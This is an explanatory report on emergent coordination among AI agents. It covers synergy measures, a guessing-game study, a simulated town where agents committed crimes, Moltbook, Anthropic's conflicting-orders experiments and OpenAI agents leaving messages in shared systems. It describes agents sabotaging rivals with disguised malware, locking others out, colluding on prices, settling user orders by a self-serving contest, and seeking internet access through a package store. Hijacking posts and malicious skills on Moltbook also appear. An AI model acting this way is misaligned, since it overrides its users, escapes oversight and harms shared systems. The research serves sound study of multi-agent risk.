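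### Testing whether a group is more than its parts

Agreement is easy to see, but members of a group can also coordinate by doing different things. To detect this, researchers measure *synergy*, which is information that several parts provide together and none provides alone.

Suppose that two agents each choose 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, and we want to predict whether their choices differ.

| First agent | Second agent | Do they differ? |
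|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | No |

If we know only one agent's choice, the answer is still equally likely to be yes or no, so either choice alone gives 0 bits of information about it. If we know both choices, we know the answer for certain, so together they give 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

*Partial information decomposition* generalises this idea. It divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about a target $T$ into four parts:

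$$I(X_1, X_2; T) = U_1 + U_2 + R + S.$$

$U_1$ and $U_2$ are the information that only the first source and only the second source provide, $R$ is the redundant information that either source could provide, and $S$ is the synergy. In the coin example, $S = 1$ and the other terms are 0. If both agents instead copied a single coin toss and we wanted to predict that toss, $R$ would be 1 and $S$ would be 0.

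*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that collective behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information. This would make claims of emergence testable, but it fits conventions poorly. Once a population has settled, we can infer every agent's letter from any one agent's, so the information is redundant. Any synergy would have to be in the process that led to agreement. Synergy also does not require interaction, since the two agents in the coin example never influenced each other. A useful test has to compare a group's behaviour with what similar but uncoordinated agents would produce.

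Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, made such comparisons using a guessing game. Ten agents each named a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents usually fail at this game. Suppose the target is 63. Ten guesses of 6 total 60 and ten guesses of 7 total 70, so the group may alternate between 60 and 70 forever. They can succeed if seven agents guess 6 and three guess 7, but nobody has told them who should guess which number.

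Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts, all of which included advice to narrow the range by guessing its midpoint. The first prompt added nothing to this. The second added a persona for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added personas and an instruction to consider what the other agents might guess and to complement them.

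One of his measures was how much synergy each pair of agents' current guesses carried about their next ones. He compared this with the synergy in shuffled versions of the data, which preserve the guesses but disrupt the coordination. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt.

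Another measure concerned the group's total error, $V$. It asked whether the present error predicts the next one better than the individual guesses $X_k$ do when we add up what each predicts separately:

$$S_{\text{macro}} = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

A positive value suggests that the whole contains information its parts lack. About 3.5% of groups passed this test individually, which is no more than chance would produce. Riedl's positive result comes from pooling all the groups, so it is weak evidence about any particular group.

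The prompts had a clearer effect on whether the agents' behaviour related to the goal. Only under the third prompt did the combined behaviour of three agents predict the next error. Agents under that prompt also differed more consistently from one another, with some regularly guessing higher or lower. But including a third agent did not improve on the prediction from the best pair. Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the shared feedback, not forming more complex combinations.

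These differences did not significantly change how often the groups succeeded. Across all groups, synergy and redundancy predicted success only together. This makes sense because the agents in the game have to pursue the same total while making different guesses.

The synergy findings also depend on the method. When Riedl divided the guesses into three levels instead of two and used simulated midpoint guessers as the baseline, only the third prompt produced significant synergy. With a simpler correction for trends over time, all the prompts except the third did. The study provides evidence that prompts can change how a group coordinates, but the amount of synergy under each prompt is much less certain.

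Riedl also tried other models. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while a Llama model with 8 billion parameters largely failed to stop the swings. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback.

Synergy also doesn't measure autonomy. Riedl's third prompt asked the agents to complement one another, so he had given them the freedom to coordinate that way. He hadn't asked for the synergy that appeared under the plain prompt, but it didn't lead the groups in any consistent direction.

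### Emergence AI's simulated town

In May 2026, Emergence AI, a New York start-up that sells agent software to businesses, published a much less restricted experiment. The experiment ran five simulated towns, each with ten agents, for up to 15 days. The agents had different roles, used a currency and held town hall meetings, according to Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). They could also manage resources, vote and create places such as libraries and police stations. Malwarebytes (2026) reports that the company told the agents not to commit crimes.

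Four towns each ran on a single model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of models. Euronews (2026) describes the results for the single-model towns. The exact total for Gemini and the figures for the mixed town come from the company's graph, as reported by the blog alphai.cz (2026).

| Model | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes were still rising when the run ended |
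| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | All the agents died within four days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All the agents died within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |

The totals are hard to compare because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's town averaged about 46 crimes a day over 15 days, and Grok's averaged about the same over four. GPT-5 Mini's town had almost no crime, but its agents failed to do what they needed to survive. Gizmodo points out that the experiment does not seem to define what counts as a crime.

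Fortune (2026) describes five simulations, one for each row of the table. Ashery and colleagues' populations chose different letters in different runs of the same model, and chance can affect a town in many more ways. A single early theft or fire might change everything that follows. The results show that such outcomes are possible with these models, not that Claude towns are generally peaceful or that Grok towns generally collapse.

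The company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, and his co-authors wrote that over long periods "agents do not simply follow static rules mechanically". The agents went beyond their instructions if they committed crimes after the company had told them not to. They also changed their surroundings, in one case by setting fire to a police station. But an agent can steal or start a fire alone. To test whether the group mattered, the company could compare the towns with ten agents that each live alone in a copy of the town. If the isolated agents commit as many crimes, interaction is probably not the cause.

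The mixed town recorded 352 crimes, although two of its four models had committed almost none in their own towns. Grok and Gemini agents could have committed all of them, or the peaceful models could have changed their behaviour when living with other models. Counting crimes by agent over several runs would help to distinguish these explanations.

Emergence AI could watch the towns and stop them, so it kept designer control throughout. It also had a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents need long-term testing, because the simulation platform is one of its products, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*.

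### Replayed experiments and leading prompts

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of experiments like these. In 2025, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg argued that the naming-game results would look the same if the models were reproducing published studies from that data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agreed that contamination is an important problem but maintained that it does not explain their main findings.

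Their answer rests partly on the original design, in which they replaced the letters with random six-character strings. The model had no initial preference between the strings, but its populations still settled on one more often than the other. The model could not have learned from published studies which string should win, but it could have learned from them that players copy their partners. The points also reward copying, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents were following what the model had learned or responding to the points.

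Changing the rewards can separate these explanations. Bin Tareaf did this most clearly with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player offers another a share of 100 points. Normally, neither player gets anything if the second rejects the offer, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the second player received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any offer below 40.

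Only one of the twelve models used the correct threshold for accepting offers. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to the human threshold and suggests that it was reproducing results from its training data. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when rejecting would have earned 40, so its choices fit neither the published results nor the rewards.

Results can also come from the experimenter's wording. Ashery and colleagues found that their agents sometimes accepted a loss in order to hurt their partner, even though the prompt called the game a "partnership". When Bin Tareaf presented a persona as a table instead of a sentence, one model's rate of forming conventions fell from 90% to zero. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) warns that any choice of wording can bias an agent's answers, though it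 also cites a study in which rewording changed the quantities but left the overall pattern similar.

Ashery and colleagues tried two other versions of their prompt, one written as a narrative and one as bullet points, and a biased consensus emerged with both. Bin Tareaf found that convention formation was the only result that held up across enough changes to count as robust. We can therefore be fairly confident that many language models form conventions when they are rewarded for matching, but much less confident in any particular value for the critical mass, which may change with the wording of the prompt as well as the model.

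Both objections apply more strongly to the simulated town. Stories and games about towns with thieves and police are common, and an instruction not to commit crimes introduces the idea of committing them. Emergence AI could test whether the instruction has this effect by running the same towns several times with and without it.

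## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Moltbook is an internet forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people may only watch. Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026. Unlike the agents in the laboratory populations, its agents belonged to thousands of people who wrote their own instructions for them. This made Moltbook closer to a real AI ecosystem, but it also made it harder to tell what the agents did by themselves.

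Most of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, free software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger that turns a language model into a personal assistant. According to the Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026), OpenClaw runs on the owner's device, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps. To join Moltbook, an agent needed only a sign-up link from its owner. Ning Li reports in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that within three days more than 150,000 agents had registered and the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day.

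Some posts looked like the beginnings of a machine culture. One announced a Church of Molt with 63 vacant seats for prophets, and its followers called themselves Crustafarians. Others claimed consciousness, declared humanity obsolete or discussed a secret language. In the posts that spread furthest, agents apparently noticed that people were watching and suggested moving to private channels, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was also impressed, but soon called the site "a dumpster fire". The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data.

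### Memory, skills and scheduled visits

An OpenClaw agent has files that persist between sessions. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, including its tone, interests and limits. An agent with write permission can edit this file, and *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites cases in which agents' personalities drifted or became hostile. An agent could therefore read a post, change the file and behave differently from then on.

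Agents can also use *skills*, add-ons that tell them how to do something new. Moltbook supplied a skill file that explained how to use the site and suggested topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". People shared many other skills, and security researchers at Cisco warned that a malicious one could take data from an owner's computer.

The third part was a timer, which OpenClaw calls a *heartbeat*, that woke the agent at intervals to read the feed and decide whether to post. Moltbook's skill file set a minimum of four hours between visits, according to Li, but Schlicht told reporters that agents checked the site about every 30 minutes.

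Together these parts made a feedback loop possible. Each agent's posts became part of what others read on their next visit, and some posts were meant to change what those readers did. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory report that found that 2.6% of the content contained instructions aimed at hijacking other agents.

### Seventeen thousand owners

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that a misconfigured database let outsiders read private data and alter posts on Moltbook. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Wiz concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

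The average of 88 agents per owner does not mean that a typical owner ran that many active agents, because a person could register any number of accounts and most accounts never posted. Li found only 55,932 authors in the first two weeks. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the site, links Schlicht's X handle to 2,328 agents, which he created for maintenance and testing, and no other handle to more than four. The database count shows that the registration figures meant little, but it cannot be used to identify who wrote any particular post.

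### Posting rhythm as evidence of human steering

Li tried to separate human steering from agent behaviour by looking at when accounts posted. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. His measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the times between an account's posts divided by their mean $\mu$:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}.$$

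Li scored accounts by how regularly they posted, so an account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. He treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. His data covered 226,938 posts up to 10 February, but 82% of the accounts had fewer than the five posts he needed to classify them. Of the remaining 9,838 accounts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. These are shares of accounts, not of activity.

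An agent can also post irregularly without human involvement. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and always publishes two posts in quick succession. The times between its posts alternate between almost zero and almost four hours, so the mean and the standard deviation are both about two hours and the score is about 1. With three posts per visit, the score is about 1.4, and the agent is classified as human-influenced even though no person intervened.

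The security breach may have distorted the scores further. Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li says the closure lasted 44 hours, but the times in his paper add up to about 68. He doesn't mention correcting for this gap. An account with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours would score about 1.9. Even a 44-hour gap would raise the score to 1.4.

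Li's main check on his method is the closure. He reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours after the site reopened had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-run accounts came back first. But elsewhere in the paper he writes that agents on timers resumed before people did. The closure might also explain the result, because it left a gap in the records of older accounts but not new ones. Its dates are uncertain too, since Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, count 19,753 active agents on 2 February, when the site was supposedly closed.

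Regular posting does not prove autonomy either, since a person can write a script that posts on schedule. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments that Li collected in the initial period, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator, though he notes that their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which is evidence against this. An observer who saw only the timing might have taken the four accounts for a collective of agents.

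### Where the famous posts came from

Li also used keywords to find which account first raised each of six popular themes, then compared how common each theme was before and after the closure.

| Theme | First account's rhythm | Fall in the theme's share | Li's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human |
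| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably human |
| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret language | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

None of the themes began with an account that Li classed as autonomous. He argues that the themes faded because people had to reconnect their agents and start prompting them again. But the phrase "my human", which he traces to Moltbook's skill file, fell more steeply than three of the themes he attributes to people. So a steep fall alone isn't enough to show that a theme came from human prompting.

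The first account to use a keyword may also have had no influence on the others. The earliest match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The theme later appeared in 14,783 posts and comments, and many of their authors may never have seen that first post. Moltbook's skill file invited agents to start discussions about "AI/agent life", so an agent that wrote about its own consciousness was doing roughly what the site had suggested. The post was therefore within the agent's granted autonomy, whether or not a person had prompted it.

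There is better evidence that people staged some of the material. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. The famous posts are therefore poor evidence of machine culture, even though Li's method can't be used to estimate how many of them were written by people.

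### Whether agents influenced one another

If a group of agents directs itself through interaction, its members should affect one another. Li, Li and Zhou looked for such effects in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February. They represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers so they could measure the distance between posts.

One test asked whether agents learned from votes. The researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, for example of ten, and picked out the most and least popular 30% in each block. They then checked whether the next block moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones:

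$$NP = \Delta_{\text{bot}} - \Delta_{\text{top}}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{top}}$ is the change in an agent's distance from the popular posts, and $\Delta_{\text{bot}}$ is the change in its distance from the unpopular ones. If an agent moved 0.05 closer to its popular posts and 0.03 further from its unpopular ones, $NP$ would be $0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08$. The actual values centred on zero and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.

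Another test compared agents' posts before and after they commented on another agent's post. On average, their later posts were no closer in meaning to that post than their earlier ones. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one drew valid references to accounts or posts.

The structure of conversations supports the same conclusion. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. The true rate is probably higher, because Li had only 11.6% of all comments and could count an exchange only if both comments were in his sample. But *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a separate study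 by Williams and Ferdinand that also found much less reciprocity than on Reddit or Bluesky.

These tests could miss some kinds of influence. An agent needed two full blocks of posts to enter the voting test, but the average author wrote only about seven posts. The most active agents supplied most of the data, and their subjects changed the least. Agents may also have learned from posts they read but did not comment on. Li, Li and Zhou assume that no people took part, but a human-run script that ignored votes would make agents in general look less adaptable.

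Other findings are more mixed. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises work in which agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kinds of posts that earned upvotes. *MoltGraph* reports that comments often triggered quick reactions from other agents. This is compatible with Li, Li and Zhou's results, since an agent can answer a comment and then return to its usual subjects. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports that agents with high karma, the site's measure of approval, had more followers, and interprets this as agents building reputations. But a feed that showed popular posts to more agents would produce the same correlation.

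The lack of adaptation is not very surprising. Moltbook did not reward agreement directly, as the naming game did, and an agent could learn from votes only if its software showed them to the model. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had not traced the site's patterns to the design of the agents. Researchers could do so by running copies of one agent, showing votes to only some of them, and comparing what they post.

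The creation of cryptocurrency tokens is a more promising candidate for emergence than the religion. Li, Li and Zhou saw token-minting schemes arise across thousands of posts and regard this as rapid coordination without stable leaders. Li found 156 posts about one such scheme, 64% of them from accounts with regular posting rhythms. But owners had a financial motive, since a token launched alongside Moltbook rose by more than 1,800%, and an owner who told an agent to mint tokens on a schedule would have left the same record. Researchers would need the owners' instructions and the agents' private logs to establish emergent autonomy, and neither is available in the public posts.

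### The sale to Meta

Schlicht had told an AI assistant to build Moltbook and wrote none of the code himself. Outsiders found the security flaw, and he needed their help to fix it. Wiz first contacted him on the evening of 31 January, and the final fix came about three hours later. Until then, anyone who found the flaw could have rewritten what thousands of agents were reading. In February, Moltbook introduced a puzzle meant to admit AI systems and keep people out, though a person could get past it by asking an AI system for the answer.

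Activity had already dropped, from 23,262 active agents on 4 February to 8,420 four days later, by Li, Li and Zhou's count. On 10 March, Meta announced that it was buying the site and hiring Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. The Associated Press reports that the companies did not disclose the price. By June, Moltbook claimed nearly 2.9 million registered agents, but only 206,839 of them had a verified human owner. The site was still running in August.

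Meta can now change the feed, rewrite the skill file, remove accounts or close Moltbook. Closing it would not stop the agents, which run on their owners' computers and would keep any changes they had made to their own files. Only the owners can reverse those changes, and an owner who hasn't kept earlier copies of those files may not know what to restore.

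## Claude agents with conflicting orders on one codebase

On Moltbook, outsiders could not see what owners had told their agents to do. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which the company's researchers wrote every instruction and could read the agents' reasoning. In one, they gave three agents contradictory orders about the same program.

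In each run, all three agents used the same version of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an online service that runs on a server. The researchers told one agent to migrate the backend to the programming language Rust, another to Go, and the third to TypeScript. They did not tell any agent that the others existed. They ran the experiment 120 times with each model and watched each run for four hours.

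The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so any of them could lock the others out.

### From replaced work to sabotage

Agents could turn hostile during a run even though none started with a reason to harm another. For example, the Rust agent might put its version on the server, and the Go agent, following its own order, might replace it. The Rust agent would then find its work gone, with nothing in its instructions to explain why. Anthropic found that agents running on every model it tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, although the others might just have had different orders.

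The agents helped make this assumption true by acting on it. When an agent protects its version against a supposed saboteur, it also blocks the other two agents, which then have more reason to suspect sabotage. Soon the suspicion is partly correct, because the others really are interfering. The bank was in a similar loop when it charged high interest rates and so caused the defaults it had predicted.

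The agents' methods became more aggressive as the runs went on. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Some agents disguised these programs or made them look like another agent's. Anthropic describes the results as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars", get stuck in "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that the fighting began within four hours of the agents noticing one another, but a whole run lasted four hours.

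Mistaking the others for saboteurs was probably not the only cause. An agent running on Mythos Preview noted that taking away the others' access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but still considered it because the alternative might be an endless cycle of replacements that left the service unusable. It was still looking for a way to finish its own task. More generally, Anthropic points out that agents keep working until they complete their objective or hit a roadblock, even when it would be better to stop and resolve an ambiguity.

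### Truces and what they settled

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one agent gave up, or all three agreed to a truce, and in the rest the agents never resolved the conflict.

| Model | How the runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, in some Mythos Preview runs by force first and then a truce |
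| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest truce rate |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, and most runs settled within two hours |

The ranking of Sonnet 5 comes from *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong that draws on Anthropic's chart. The figure for Mythos 5 equals about 118 of its 120 runs.

Truces usually began when agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not simply hostile. Many then left apologies in files or in the log of code changes, where the other agents could read them. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity, but "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon". The daemon was a background program that the agent had disguised.

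Mythos 5 agents had a high truce rate, but they also sabotaged one another. In some runs, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and may take forceful action sooner.

The truces also differed in who made the final decision. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest instead of leaving the choice to a person. They compared the application's performance in each language and agreed to keep the winner. The Rust agent had proposed measurable criteria that it expected to favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the migrations their users had asked for.

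*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, argues that these truces worked for the agents but failed two of the three users. The users never agreed to the performance test, and the agent that proposed it had an interest in the result. The test was still a reasonable way to choose a backend, and the users might have been content with a single working one. Anthropic's figures count a truce whether an agent asks for a human, which returns the decision to people, or the agents hold a contest, which moves it to the group. The 98% therefore does not measure how often people would have kept control.

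### How much the researchers built in

The researchers built in the conflict by choosing orders that could not all succeed, hiding the agents from one another and giving them the power to lock one another out. The commentary calls the setup a stress test and notes that contradictory orders and administrator rights rarely occur together in normal use. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but does not describe that case. The truce rates therefore do not measure how often such conflicts occur outside the laboratory.

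The setup did less to determine how the agents responded. Machine points out that nobody told them to attack each other. When their work disappeared, they could have stopped and asked their users what was happening. The setup alone also can't explain why most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled while nearly all those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, since all the models faced the same conditions.

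It is harder to say how much of the sabotage emerged from interaction, because an agent might react the same way to any obstacle. Anthropic could test this by pairing one agent with a simple program that restores the Python version every few minutes. If the agent still planted disguised programs and disabled accounts, the sabotage would come mainly from the individual agent. If it only reported a fault, the other agents' responses would matter more. Researchers could also tell the agents about one another from the start, or remove their administrator rights, to see which condition contributes most.

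*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), a later study by a different team, used less extreme conditions. Each simulated user had a separate agent, and all the users shared a limited resource. Their requests competed but left room for compromise. In one environment, four to sixteen simulated researchers shared an overnight budget for computing jobs, and their agents could cancel or shrink one another's jobs.

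Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen interfered with others' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 never did it. A Claude model judged whether the other agents had consented, so this comparison, which favours Claude, calls for some caution. The results suggest that agents can override one another even without contradictory orders, and that the tendency depends heavily on the model. The overriding was much milder than in Anthropic's experiment, because the agents used a tool the researchers had given them for managing jobs. Runs with interference usually achieved more for the group than other runs of the same scenario.

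The contest is the clearest case of emergent autonomy in Anthropic's experiment. No single agent could have forced the other two to accept its decision, and no user had authorised a contest to decide the language. The group therefore had its own rule for choosing among its members' orders.

### When many agents make the same choice

In the same study, some agents caused trouble without hostility because they made similar choices. Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning that copies of a model tend to act alike where people would vary. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created code branches with the same name. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

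This can be harmless for a story but harmful for a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Those that had no other way to coordinate set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Making more requests makes sense for one agent if the others make few, but when every agent does it, the requests flood the system. A limit on requests would reduce the flood without requiring the agents to agree on anything.

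In the pricing experiments, three to eight agents sold the same good. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the researchers gave them a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

After the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but sellers with identical costs would also match prices if competition pushed their prices down to cost. To distinguish collusion from competition, we would need to know how far prices stayed above the wholesale price and how the agents responded to a forced price cut, as in the Q-learning experiments.

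Agents in a group can talk to each other and still fail to use what each of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held facts that pointed to the right one. Over 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

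In another test, an agent relied on reports from four scouts without knowing that one of them sometimes lied. Newer models were better at noticing contradictions in the reports. The agents on the shared backend had been too suspicious of one another, but in this test an agent did worse if it trusted everyone. Making agents generally more trusting would therefore help on the shared backend but make them easier to deceive. Anthropic notes that people rely on reputation, courts and peer review to balance trust against suspicion, and that agents have no equivalent yet.

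### A search for software flaws by 45 agents

Interaction between agents can also help. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was new and valid. For comparison, independent agents searched places the researchers had assigned to them.

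With Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The group used about 27 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. It used fewer tokens per flaw, roughly 100,000 compared with about 310,000.

The comparison still favours the group too much, because about half the flaws it found were outside the core directories that the researchers had confined the independent agents to. If we count only the flaws in those directories but still include all the group's tokens, its token use rises to about 200,000 per flaw. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis.

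Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using about four times as many tokens. According to the LessWrong summary, the pattern was similar with Opus 4.8, where the group found 41 flaws and the independent agents found 14, with three in common. The coordinated agents searched where they expected to find the most flaws, which left gaps that assigned searches partly filled.

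The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular types of search. These specialities emerged from the group's work without anyone assigning them. But the researchers had asked the agents to find flaws and given them a forum for coordinating, so the agents were using autonomy that people had granted.

### Ownership, priorities and a leader

Anthropic did not test whether a clear owner or an arbiter would have prevented the fight over the backend. In its closest experiment, groups of between 10 and 80 agents worked on a text-based fantasy game for 12 hours. Anthropic told some groups to form teams, gave others a list of team roles, and designated one agent as chief executive in others. All the games were bad, and the way a group was organized made little difference.

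The choice of model mattered more. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were accepted because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly because they rarely edited one another's files.

Anthropic measured this with a score for code sharing. If $p_f$ is the share of file $f$ that an agent wrote, its score is

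$$C = \frac{\sum_f p_f(1-p_f)}{\sum_f p_f}.$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and 20% of another would have a sharing score of 0.13, while one that wrote 20% of each would score 0.8. Only Sonnet 5 combined relatively high sharing with a high rate of accepted changes. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents had in effect divided the files among themselves, which avoided conflict but reduced collaboration. This works when a project has many files to divide, but not when three agents must decide which language a single backend will use.

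Agents can undo one another's work even when they share an aim. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line program that could compile the Linux operating system, at a cost of $20,000. But when the work became one giant task, the agents overwrote one another's fixes.

The commentary on Anthropic's study argues that the chief executive in the game experiment had no real authority because it could not cancel work or control a budget. Results from Paliskara and colleagues suggest that this lack of authority is only part of the explanation. The researchers added a leader to the teams of Claude agents that shared a computing budget. Some leaders had sole control over starting and stopping jobs, while others could only give advice. Teams with either kind of leader did better than teams without one at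 every size tested. Teams of four and eight even outperformed a single agent that served every user when their leader was instructed to rank jobs by value.

So an adviser without special powers can help if it knows what to aim for. The teams had a clear measure of success in the value of the completed jobs, but it is much harder to specify what makes a game good. Anthropic says its models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

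Another of their experiments more closely resembles the fight over the backend. Four users each wanted a fix added to a shared codebase before a release deadline, but there wasn't time to test all four. Separate agents delivered about 80% of the value of the best possible plan, compared with over 90% for one agent serving everybody. When the researchers gave the agents the release manager's order of priority, and a leader began by dropping the last fix, the teams reached 97%. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader if they knew the order. The evidence is only five runs in each of three scenarios, but it suggests the stated priorities helped more than the leader did.

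A similar rule could have required two of the three backend agents to stop. It would not have satisfied those two agents' users, and somebody with authority over all three agents would have had to write it. Within one company, a manager could write it. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes such an arrangement, where each agent is responsible for a clear task while people set the goals and review the output. Agents from different companies may have no common manager, in which case a request for a human could reach three people who each think their own order should stand.

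In the experiment, Anthropic could see the whole conflict and delete the machines afterwards, but an ordinary user might see only that a migration had failed. The apologies and explanations that some agents left would help the user, but in a run that ended by force, the winning agent could report only that it had finished its task.

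## OpenAI agents leaving messages in shared systems, May to July 2026

OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another during ordinary training, and the company took about two months to understand what this could lead to. The agents left them in a store of software packages inside OpenAI and, separately, on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki on the public internet. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, had set up the fight over the backend themselves and could watch it from the start.

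Most of what we know about the store comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But METR's review did not cover the incidents in training, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

### From a stray file to a message board

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several files on Google Drive. The agent could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to reach the internet through the package store, one of the few tools it had. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

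OpenAI's account starts with this file, but according to the timeline at the end of the same report, agents wrote the first known file to the store on 20 April. They had therefore been leaving files there for at least three weeks before any of them asked for a reply in a note.

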